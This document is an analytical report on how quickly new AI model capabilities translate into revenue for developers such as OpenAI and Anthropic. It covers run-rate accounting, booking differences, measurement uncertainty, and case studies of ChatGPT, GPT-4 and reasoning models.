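# How quickly jumps in AI capability appear in AI developers' revenue

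## How AI developers' revenue is measured, and what counts as a lag

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They release new models several times a year. Many are only slightly better than earlier ones, but occasionally a frontier model, one at or near the best capability available at its release, can do work that earlier models could not. Customers may start paying for the new ability within weeks, take years to do so, or never pay much for it.

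The lag is the time between the public release of a capability and a visible change in revenue or usage. Its length matters to investors and AI forecasters because revenue, unlike benchmark scores, depends on what customers will pay for. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, You and Bye (2026) treat each further quarter of very fast revenue growth as evidence about where AI is heading. By their count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Some of that growth came from better models, and some came from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to more users and uses. You and Bye think both have mattered a great deal since 2023, but the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

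### Where the money comes from

AI developers sell subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT for a fixed monthly fee. They also charge programmers who build software on their models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model. These programmers pay by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Large organisations sign contracts that may cover accounts for their staff, metered use, or both. AI developers also sell through cloud companies, which rent out computing power and offer AI models alongside it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), and Anthropic's income comes from metered usage and subscriptions, with no advertising. OpenAI relied much less on cloud sales in its early growth. In mid-2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's cut of what Microsoft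 earned from reselling its models made up just 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

How customers pay affects how soon a better model can raise revenue. A software company that sends a new model twice as much work through the API owes roughly twice as much that same month, if the price per token stays the same. A subscriber on a flat fee owes the same amount however good the new model is, so subscription revenue rises only when new people sign up, existing subscribers move to a more expensive plan, or fewer cancel. A fixed-price contract for a thousand staff accounts may bring in nothing extra until the customer adds accounts or renews.

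### Run-rate and recognised revenue

The number in most headlines is run-rate revenue, or annualized revenue: recent revenue, usually the last month's, scaled up to a full year. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, defined it in 2024 as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic uses a slightly different rule and set it out in the papers for its share sale. These began with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. The rule, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, gives it from a November amendment, is:

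run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Suppose that a company bills $1 billion for usage in 28 days and collects $500 million a month in subscriptions. Its run rate is then $13 billion for usage plus $6 billion for subscriptions, or $19 billion. Thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days, so multiplying by 13 gives almost exactly a year of usage, and every window holds four whole weeks. March is nearly 11% longer than February, so a company that bills by use and measures by calendar month could report that much growth from the calendar alone. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had obtained the same formula from an unnamed source in May, in a passage reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The match suggests that Anthropic's figures from spring and autumn 2026 use the same definition.

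Recognised revenue is what a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules (GAAP in the United States). In a fast-growing company, it falls far below the run rate. Anthropic recognised $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo, while You and Bye put its run rate at the end of that year at $9 billion. Both figures can be right, because recognised revenue adds up all twelve months, most of which brought in much less than the last, while the run rate multiplies the latest month by twelve.

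Run rate and recognised revenue both take time to show the full size of a jump. If usage revenue rose by 40% on the day of a release and was otherwise flat, a run rate based on the previous 28 days would show half of the increase after two weeks and all of it after four. If the release fell in the middle of a quarter, that quarter's recognised revenue would rise by only 20%, and the full effect would appear in the next quarter. The run rate therefore shows changes sooner, but it is more easily distorted. According to Ehsan, Anthropic cautions in its filing that the figure is not a forecast, has not been independently verified, can swing because of holidays, and may include money from customers the company later finds to have broken its usage policies.

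A single large bill can also raise a run rate. In May 2026 an unnamed consultant told the news site Axios that a client had spent $500 million in one month after failing to cap its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) pointed out that such a month, multiplied by twelve, adds $6 billion to a run rate. That is about an eighth of the $47 billion run rate Anthropic had just announced. The story is second-hand and may be exaggerated, but any customer that spent this much in a month would have the same effect.

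### Full price or only a cut

Cloud sales also make revenue hard to compare, because OpenAI and Anthropic book them differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI books certain partner sales net, recording only the portion it receives. The choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is an agent, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. McKenna accepts that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, and both treatments comply with GAAP.

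The effect on comparisons can be large, as reports on OpenAI showed in the autumn of 2026. In September, Axios and other outlets put its annualized revenue at $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) lowered the figure to $50 billion. The gap came from how revenue was counted, not from a collapse in sales. The $70 billion included partner sales at their full price because investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's, and journalists reported it as OpenAI's ordinary figure. On the same day, Reuters cited a source who said OpenAI had told investors its September figure was almost $50 billion (carried by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*).

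This kind of error can easily be mistaken for the effect of a new model. At the start of September, OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion. Compared with that number, the $70 billion figure implies growth of up to 75% within weeks, which a reader might have attributed to a model release. The corrected figure implies growth closer to 25%. Two thirds of the apparent increase came from a change in what the number included.

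No fixed percentage converts one company's figure into the other's terms. Booking sales at full price added about 40% to OpenAI's $50 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would take only about 6 to 10% off Anthropic's total. The adjustment depends on how much of a company's business goes through partners and what share the partners keep. Within one company, growth rates stay comparable as long as both hold steady. But if customers switch from buying directly to buying through a cloud company, net revenue falls or grows more slowly even though they spend as much as before.

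### From finished model to published figure

Four delays separate a finished model from a revenue figure that outsiders can see: the time from completion to release, from release to adoption, from adoption to billing, and from billing to disclosure.

Before releasing a finished model, developers test it, prepare products around it and find the computing power to serve it. They hold some models back from general sale for longer. After the release, customers have to hear of the model, try it and rebuild some of their work around it. This can take an afternoon for a programmer who only has to change one line of code, and much longer for a bank whose lawyers must first approve the system. Customers who pay by the token are billed almost as soon as they use the model, but flat fees and fixed contracts may not change until an upgrade or renewal.

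Anthropic's disclosure of its revenue has varied most with its own circumstances. While it was private, it tended to announce its run rate alongside other news. Willison lists three such announcements in 2026, on 12 February, 6 April and 29 May, which accompanied two funding rounds and a partnership with Google and Broadcom. They were 53 days apart, so a reader relying on them alone could see that revenue had risen a great deal, but not when in each gap it had risen. Press reports supplied some of the missing dates. Bloomberg reported in August that the run rate had passed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and You and Bye date that level to the end of July. Anthropic then disclosed its figures sooner because of the share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes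 an amended filing, published on 2 November, that gave results for the quarter to 30 September. Anthropic published its run rate for 31 October on 10 November.

This report measures lag from a model's release, because customers cannot buy the model before then and outsiders seldom know when the developer finished it. The lag ends on the date the changed revenue figure applies to, wherever the sources give it, rather than the date of the news report, so that late reporting does not lengthen the measured lag. The time before release also counts when the question is how far revenue trails the best AI that exists, including models still inside the laboratories.

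### How small a change the figures can show

Most revenue figures from before the Anthropic filing come from executives' remarks, leaked documents and unnamed sources. Epoch AI gathers them in a public database, grades each as "Confident" or "Likely", and warns that no single data point is completely reliable. Some entries are annualized from one month's revenue and others from a quarter's. A few may refer to annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales.

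To estimate revenues in 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI fitted growth curves to such reports, allowing for errors of about 30% either way in the amount and about two weeks either way in the date. Both are 90% intervals, ranges intended to contain the true value nine times in ten. The wide margin for the amount seems reasonable, because that analysis lists OpenAI at $1.6 billion a year for the end of 2023, while a later Epoch AI page lists $2 billion, 25% more, for nearly the same date.

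A hypothetical company shows how such margins affect the measurement of lags. Its run rate is $10 billion and triples each year, which is compound growth of about 9.6% a month. This is close to OpenAI's actual pace, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.2 times a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025. A new model then raises the company's monthly growth to 20% from the day the model is released.

| Months after release | Old path ($ billion) | New path ($ billion) | Difference |
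|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 20% |
| 3 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 31% |
| 4 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 44% |

Revenue that grows 20% a month increases almost ninefold in a year, but it still takes about three months to exceed its old path by 30%. Until then, a single reported figure on the new path could just as well be an inaccurate report from a company still on the old one. An observer with these data would therefore measure a lag of about three months, even though the example assumes none.

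The wait can be longer because the starting figure is also uncertain. If both reports have independent errors of 30%, the margin of error on the ratio between them is roughly 42%, and the wait grows to nearly four months. Misdating a report adds further error. At 20% growth a month, revenue rises about 9% in two weeks.

A short lag can be measured when the revenue response is large and the figures are frequent. An abrupt jump is easier to see than a change in growth rate. If a release raised revenue by half at once, a 28-day window would show the full increase after four weeks. When a company always counts revenue the same way, much of the error cancels when one figure is divided by another. The accounts in a share-sale filing are also far more exact than a leak, though they are quarterly. Curve-fitting cannot recover a short lag from sparse figures. Epoch AI had no report for Anthropic between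 October 2023, when revenue was $100 million a year, and January 2025, when it was $875 million a year, so that series cannot be used to measure the lag for any model released in those fifteen months. Google DeepMind's sales are included in those of a much larger company, so Epoch AI inferred its revenue from web traffic and app use, with a possible error of a factor of five in either direction.

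### Growth after a release

Even if the figures are accurate and revenue grows faster soon after a release, the release may not be the cause. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI told investors in 2026 that its growth had accelerated after the launch of its GPT-5.6 models. Later in the launch month, it also cut the prices of two models, one by 80%. An 80% cut reduces revenue unless customers use at least five times as many tokens, as they sometimes do when a model is cheap. Better models, lower prices and other events that month could each have contributed to the faster growth, and a monthly total doesn't separate their effects.

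The same problem arises when growth slows. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers several reasons: some users disliked its recent Opus models, OpenAI's rival Astra was impressive, Anthropic's Fable model came with data-retention terms that put customers off, and some people claim that AI use dips in those months anyway. Mowshowitz gives most weight to how good Anthropic's models were relative to their rivals. That is plausible, but the quarterly figure would look the same if the summer holidays had caused most of the slowdown.

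A new model's share of sales shows how fast customers move to it, but not how much revenue its release added. Models released in the six months to 30 September earned over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the S-1 figure cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Many of the customers using them would have kept paying for the old model, and only spending beyond that is a gain from the release. Other customers come from a competitor, which raises one company's revenue but leaves the total for the two about the same. You and Bye therefore add OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together, and this combined figure is the better guide to whether a capability has created new demand.

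Ideally, one would compare a company's revenue after a release with the revenue it would have had over the same weeks without the release, but nobody can observe the latter. The closest substitute is the spending of similar customers who did not yet have the model, because it reached one cloud company or subscription plan a month before another. If spending rises above its trend among customers who have the model but not among those still waiting, the time of year and general market growth don't explain the difference. Developers have the records needed for this comparison but rarely publish them.

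Outsiders have to rely on the earlier revenue trend for comparison. They can extend it past the release date and check whether revenue departed from it after the release rather than before. They can also check whether the products that the model improved grew faster than the rest of the business, and whether rivals' growth sped up in the same weeks, although a rival that is losing customers to the new model is a poor comparison. A single case can still mislead. Several releases followed by similar jumps are harder to attribute to chance, provided that the count includes the strong models that were followed by no unusual change in revenue.

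## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

The first large jump in an AI developer's revenue came in 2023. OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, and by August 2023 its annual run rate was about $1 billion. Between November 2022 and March 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot, a paid subscription to it, a cheap model for programmers, and a far more capable model, GPT-4. Accounts of the growth usually credit ChatGPT, but the lag between the jump in capability and the revenue depends on which of these releases brought in the money.

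The table lists these releases alongside OpenAI's reported revenue. The 2022 figure comes from The Information, and the run rates come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. The Financial Times reported a higher figure for December 2023, $2 billion, according to Quartz.

| Date | Release | Revenue reported for about that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3, through a private API | none |
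| November 2021 | API without a waiting list | none |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, free of charge | $28 million in all of 2022 |
| 1 February 2023 | ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month | $210 million a year at the "start of 2023" |
| 1 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap API model | none |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | none |
| 28 August 2023 | ChatGPT Enterprise, for companies | $1 billion a year |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $1.3 billion a year in mid-October, $1.6 billion at the end of December |

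### GPT-3 on sale

GPT-3 is a language model that continues whatever text a user types in. When OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, it admitted only approved developers and reviewed every application before it could go live. The reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, because OpenAI thought that letting people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as a general chatbot does, risked misuse. OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in November 2021, saying that better safeguards had made it unnecessary (OpenAI, 2021).

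People used GPT-3 a good deal despite these limits. Nine months after the launch, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI earned little from this use. Its revenue of $28 million for 2022 averaged $2.3 million a month, including December, when ChatGPT was already out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) that GPT-3 had been doing "fine" but not great, and that companies had built a real business on it only in copywriting.

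One of those companies was Jasper, which built a writing tool on OpenAI's models and sold it from January 2022 for $49 a month. Some customers were therefore willing to pay that much for this kind of text a year before OpenAI had its own subscription, but OpenAI received only the API fees. According to Earnest Analytics' *Paid subscription Jasper AI losing momentum to freemium AI tools like ChatGPT*, which draws on credit card data, Jasper's growth peaked about a year later, as ChatGPT entered the market. OpenAI then took more than 70% of consumer spending on AI tools.

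GPT-3's small revenue thus understates what people would have paid for a convenient product. But the model's quality was also a limit. Altman said that OpenAI had talked about making a chatbot before it opened the API, but had not thought the model good enough. OpenAI spent part of the time between 2020 and 2022 improving its models, and customers could hardly have bought those improvements sooner.

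### A chat window on a familiar model

Most of that improvement was already on sale when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished its original training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). People wrote example conversations and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, said that standard benchmarks showed no great difference in raw ability between it and earlier models, though it was easier to use. Jan Leike, who also worked on it, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. OpenAI also put a closely related model, text-davinci-003, on the API in the week of the launch, VentureBeat reported.

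Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract many users. According to an account reproduced in Willison (2023), the highest bet in a staff pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT had a million within five days. The million figure comes from OpenAI's own executives. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, Korzekwa (2023) could trace it only to a tweet by Altman but saw no strong reason to doubt it. Korzekwa also found that the game Pokémon GO had grown faster, so ChatGPT's growth was exceptional but not a record.

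Programmers could already buy the underlying model through the API, but there was no similar rush there in the months before ChatGPT. This suggests that the free chat window caused the rush, rather than a leap in the model's ability. The two causes can't be separated completely, because the training on conversations also changed the model and may have made ChatGPT more useful in ways that the benchmarks of the time didn't measure. But the amount of extra training was small.

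In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, a month before OpenAI released the model itself. Bing therefore had a better model than ChatGPT, which still ran on GPT-3.5. But The Decoder reported that summer that visits to Bing had fallen since peaking in February and March and were only slightly above their November 2022 level. This suggests that in early 2023 a better model was not enough to attract a large audience. The comparison is loose, because Bing was a distant second to Google in search and its chatbot was part of a search page.

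### Something to buy

ChatGPT was free for its first two months, while its user base grew quickly. OpenAI then launched a subscription, Plus, in the United States on 1 February 2023 and extended it to other countries on 10 February. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), subscribers paid $20 a month for access at busy times, faster answers and priority for new features. The announcement did not promise a more capable model, so until GPT-4 arrived six weeks after the launch, subscribers were paying mainly for speed and reliability.

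Enough users paid for ChatGPT Plus to change OpenAI's finances almost at once. In May 2023, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI's Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* that revenue had reached a pace of hundreds of millions of dollars a year just weeks after Plus launched. Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2023, $210 million a year, is consistent with this report. That is $17.5 million a month, more than seven times the monthly average for 2022, and about 760,000 subscribers would account for the whole increase. The figure probably covers the first weeks of subscriptions, but the month is unclear from the reports. If "start of 2023" means January, before Plus existed, the increase came from developers.

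A better test came in November 2023, when OpenAI stopped selling Plus to new customers but left the chatbot and its models in place. Altman announced the pause on 14 November, eight days after a conference at which OpenAI had presented GPT-4 Turbo and other new features. He said the surge in usage had exceeded the company's capacity (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Pauses Subscriptions as Surging Demand Surpasses Capacity*). Ariel (2023), in *ChatGPT Unpaused Paid SUbscriptions and Revenue Is at an All-Time High*, found that app revenue stopped growing immediately and then dropped sharply as existing subscribers left. It rose to a new high when OpenAI reopened sales in December. App sales were only part of the total, but they show that demand can respond to a release within days while revenue falls because the developer has too few chips to serve more customers.

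OpenAI's finance chief argues more broadly that extra computing capacity would have brought the company customers and revenue faster (Friar, 2026). *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* shows OpenAI's revenue and capacity both growing about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But Friar had an interest in making this argument, since OpenAI was spending heavily on data centres, and the parallel growth doesn't show whether capacity drove revenue or the reverse. The pause in November 2023 is firmer evidence that capacity sometimes limited revenue.

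Subscriptions brought in most of OpenAI's revenue in 2023. *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reports, from financial documents reviewed by the New York Times, that ChatGPT brought in $700 million that year. Epoch AI lists about $1 billion for the whole company, which leaves roughly $300 million, mostly from businesses and programmers building on the models. That $300 million is about ten times OpenAI's entire revenue in 2022.

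The new subscription cannot explain this second increase, because programmers had been able to buy access since 2020. Higher prices cannot explain it either. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, according to Willison's note from that day, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. ChatGPT had shown programmers and their managers what the models could do, the new price made many more uses affordable, and GPT-4 made harder ones possible. All three probably contributed, but the published figures do not show how much of the $300 million came from each.

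### What GPT-4 added

Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, some time before the public could use it, and had first planned to launch its chatbot with that model. Altman and some other staff came to think that a new interface and a much better model would be too much at once, so OpenAI released the chatbot first with the weaker GPT-3.5. He considered this lucky because the company could barely keep its servers running even with the smaller demand.

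After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Plus was the main way to use it, and free ChatGPT users kept GPT-3.5. Any effect on revenue should therefore appear among subscribers, while website traffic mostly reflects people who did not have the new model. Traffic growth slowed steadily before and after the release. Similarweb, which estimates website visits, put monthly growth at 131.6% in January, 62.5% in February, 55.8% in March and 12.6% in April, when the site had about 1.76 billion visits. Visits per day, which allow for the short February, grew by about 132%, 80%, 41% and 16%.

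ChatGPT's traffic fell for the first time in June 2023, by 9.7%, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT's explosive growth shows first decline in traffic since launch* (2023). An analyst at Similarweb thought the novelty was wearing off. A Google researcher quoted by Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*, attributed the fall to the school holidays, when students have no homework to use it for. Either explanation could be right. Visits to OpenAI's site for developers rose by 3.1% that month.

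Revenue still kept climbing. At the end of August OpenAI was earning about $80 million a month, though it had not expected to reach $1 billion a year until 2024, according to Taylor (2023) in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*. ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, can't have contributed, because OpenAI launched it the day before the report appeared, so the growth must have come from Plus and the API. By October the annual run rate was $1.3 billion, which The Information described as coming "largely from subscriptions" in *OpenAI's Revenue Crossed $1.3 Billion Annualized Rate*.

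This combination of flat or falling free use and rising revenue is what one would expect if GPT-4 led more of ChatGPT's existing users to pay. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 was the cause, because people chose for themselves whether to subscribe and OpenAI was also adding other features. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) lists plugins in March, web browsing in May and a tool for running code in July.

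OpenAI did not publish monthly subscriber counts from before and after 14 March, and outside estimates begin too late to allow that comparison. The data firm YipitData estimated that Plus had 1.5 million sign-ups in the United States by early July, according to Inquirer Business. By September, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had estimated more than two million American subscribers, according to *ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions Are Raking Hundreds of Millions in Cash for OpenAI* (2023). At $20 a month, two million subscribers would bring in $480 million a year, nearly half of OpenAI's run rate at the time, and subscribers in other countries would add to that. The two estimates come from different firms, so the gap between them is a poor measure of growth over the summer.

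The total for 2023 gives a rough idea of when revenue rose. If monthly revenue had grown at a steady rate from $17.5 million in January to $83 million in August and then followed the reported run rates, the total would be about $800 million, or $850 million with the higher report for December. Epoch AI lists $1 billion. The additional $150 million to $200 million most plausibly came between February and July, for which there are no monthly reports. Revenue in those months would then have averaged around $70 million a month, rather than the $41 million implied by steady growth. This suggests a steep rise in late winter or spring and slower growth over the summer. However, errors in such reports could account for the difference, and Plus and GPT-4 launched too close together for the annual total to separate their effects. Epoch AI's own revenue curve doesn't help, because it assumes a jump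 at the launch of Plus.

Spending data from Earnest Analytics also point to an early rise. New paid sign-ups slowed rapidly during 2023, but revenue kept growing because many earlier customers stayed. Six months after joining, customers from February 2023 were still spending 65% of their initial amount, compared with 49% for those who joined in March, when GPT-4 was released. If GPT-4 attracted many of the March customers, they were quicker to leave. But a product's first customers tend to be its keenest, and the February group also had GPT-4 for most of their six months.

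The surge began before GPT-4, but GPT-4 probably did a good deal to keep people paying and to win over users who had seen no reason to pay for faster answers.

### Growth in 2024

OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly in 2024. Palazzolo and colleagues reported that Altman told staff in June that the run rate had reached $3.4 billion. An OpenAI spokesperson called the numbers "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says*. Better figures came out later. Leaked financial documents described by TechSpot give revenue of $3.7 billion for the year, the amount OpenAI had forecast to investors that September. Friar puts the run rate at $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024.

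Most of this growth came before OpenAI released another model that improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Much of it must therefore have been diffusion. Isaac and Griffith saw documents showing that growth spiked after OpenAI let people use ChatGPT without an account, which made the product easier to access without improving the model. By June 2024, about 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month, and roughly 10 million paid for ChatGPT. The company expected ChatGPT's revenue to rise from $700 million to $2.7 billion over the year.

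You and Bye see a threshold and then a slowdown in these two years, with revenue growing more than tenfold when ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived and then threefold. Threefold growth was still very fast for a company of that size, and it means one capability can keep adding revenue long after the first response to it. Measuring only the first few months after the jump would have missed most of the revenue that eventually came from GPT-4-level models.

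### Which release to count from

OpenAI's revenue first reached a pace of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in about February or March 2023. That was about two years and nine months after GPT-3 arrived on the API in June 2020, and a little over a year after the first GPT-3.5-type models arrived there around the start of 2022. It was three to four months after the launch of ChatGPT, which was free for its first two months, and weeks after the launch of ChatGPT Plus.

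The evidence favours counting from ChatGPT's release. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023, and the company earned about five times that. Its managers had known for months how good GPT-4 was and planned to release it early in 2023, so the forecast presumably allowed for the better model. They had not foreseen how popular the chatbot would be, and SiliconANGLE (2024) likewise attributes the extra revenue to unexpectedly strong sales of ChatGPT Plus. The managers may also have underestimated what GPT-4 would earn, which would weaken this inference but not reverse it.

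On this reading, customers responded very quickly once they had a product they could use and a way to pay for it. Most of the delay after GPT-3 came from OpenAI, which was improving its models, restricting open-ended applications and leaving others to build products for the public. But the quick response also depended on a model with GPT-3.5's abilities. Altman's account suggests that far fewer people would have paid if OpenAI had offered the GPT-3 of 2020 with a chat window and a $20 subscription.

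The revenue lag for GPT-4 alone can be estimated only as a range, from weeks to a few months. Subscribers could upgrade on the day of its release, so some revenue may have followed within days, but the first dated run rate after the release came five and a half months later. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, the lag is seven months longer.

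## Reasoning models, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5

The next large advance after GPT-4 came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and OpenAI thought the change big enough to restart its numbering at 1. Revenue grew very fast over the following year, but about as fast as it had before the release, so o1's effect is much harder to find than ChatGPT's.

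### What o1-preview could do

Earlier models began answering immediately. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make o1 produce a long chain of intermediate steps first. The model learned to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes and change approach when one failed. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more computing per question. Better answers therefore cost more to produce, which affected how OpenAI could sell them.

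The gains were large in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1-preview solved 45%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 51% and o1-preview 73%. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1-preview in the 62nd. The finished o1 reached 74% on the AIME, 77% on GPQA Diamond and the 89th percentile on Codeforces.

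o1-preview helped less with much of what people did with ChatGPT. Human trainers comparing unlabelled answers for OpenAI preferred it to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. It also could not browse the web or read uploaded files at first. OpenAI (2024) told customers in its launch announcement that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common uses in the near term.

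### Scarce, then expensive, then free

OpenAI limited use of the new model. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could at first send o1-preview 30 messages a week, which OpenAI raised to 50 five days later. Only developers in usage tier 5 could use it through the API, at 20 requests a minute and without function calling, which lets a model operate other software. OpenAI soon raised the developers' limit to 500 requests a minute. It kept subscribers' limits tighter because o1-preview was expensive to serve, according to Neowin's *OpenAI increases o1 and o1 mini API rate limits for developers*.

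Plus subscribers paid nothing extra for these messages, but in December 2024 OpenAI began charging separately for heavy use. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a $200-a-month plan, ten times the price of Plus, with unlimited access to o1 and a "pro mode" that used more computing on each question. To show the benefit of pro mode, OpenAI counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. Pro's revenue is unknown because the published subscriber counts combine Pro with Plus, but half a million Pro subscribers would have brought in $1.2 billion a year.

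OpenAI gave free users their first reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, less than five months after o1-preview. OpenAI (2025) described the small model as matching o1 in mathematics, coding and science at medium effort. Free users could try it by selecting "Reason", and Plus subscribers got 150 messages a day. The release came days after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew intense attention with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could use for free. OpenAI released the full-sized o3 in April.

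### OpenAI's revenue beside the releases

The table compares OpenAI's reported run rate with a path that starts at $2 billion at the end of 2023 and grows 3.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period up to August 2025.

| Date | Reported run rate ($ billion) | Steady path ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 2.0 |
| End of 2024 | 5 to 6 | 6.4 |
| Early June 2025 | 10 | 10.7 |
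| Around 1 August 2025 | 12 to 13 | 12.6 |
| End of 2025 | 21.4 | 20.5 |

Estimates of OpenAI's run rate differ most for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) puts it at $5 billion, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) at about $5.5 billion, and Friar at $6 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the June figure excludes licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-off deals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Doubles Yearly Revenue to $12 Billion* (2025) cites a report of $12 billion for late July, and Epoch AI lists $13 billion for August. The year-end figure comes from The Standard's *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports*.

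OpenAI's revenue growth did not speed up in the first months after o1-preview. Its run rate had been $3.4 billion in June 2024, so the reports for December imply that revenue was growing by a factor of two to three per year, somewhat slower than the steady path. Revenue grew faster in 2025, by a factor of 3.6 to 4.3 depending on which starting figure is right. A delayed response to reasoning models could explain some of the faster growth, but OpenAI made many other changes that year.

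### A test for a change in the growth rate

Epoch AI fitted two models in a statistical test of OpenAI's revenue growth, using reports from March 2023 to August 2025. In one, revenue grows at a constant rate. In the other, the growth rate changes once, on a date determined by the fit, without a sudden jump in revenue.

The model with two rates always fits at least as well, because it can copy the simpler one by using the same rate twice. To choose between them, Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each quantity it has to estimate:

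BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of estimated quantities, and L is the likelihood of the data under the model's best fit. A lower BIC indicates the better model. A break adds two quantities, the second growth rate and the date of the change, which raises the penalty by 2 × ln(n). Adding the break therefore lowers the BIC only if it makes the data more than n times as likely, which for 15 revenue reports means more than 15 times as likely.

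Epoch AI preferred the model with a break in the growth rate, which it placed at the end of 2023, more than eight months before o1-preview. Revenue grew 13.8-fold a year before the break (90% interval 9.5 to 20) and 3.2-fold a year after it (3.0 to 3.4). The break therefore reflects the slowdown after ChatGPT's first year. The model uses a single growth rate for the next nineteen months, in which OpenAI released o1-preview, ChatGPT Pro, o3-mini and o3.

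This is good evidence against a jump on the scale of 2023, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Epoch AI allowed for only one break in growth, and would have placed it at the large slowdown at the end of 2023 even if growth had also changed a little in September 2024. A later analysis by Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by starting when OpenAI's revenue reached $1 billion a year, after most of the initial surge. Constant growth of 3.4 times a year accounts for 99% of the variation in those figures (R² of 0.99). In the same analysis, Epoch AI found weak evidence of a break in Anthropic's growth in July 2025 and reported none for OpenAI.

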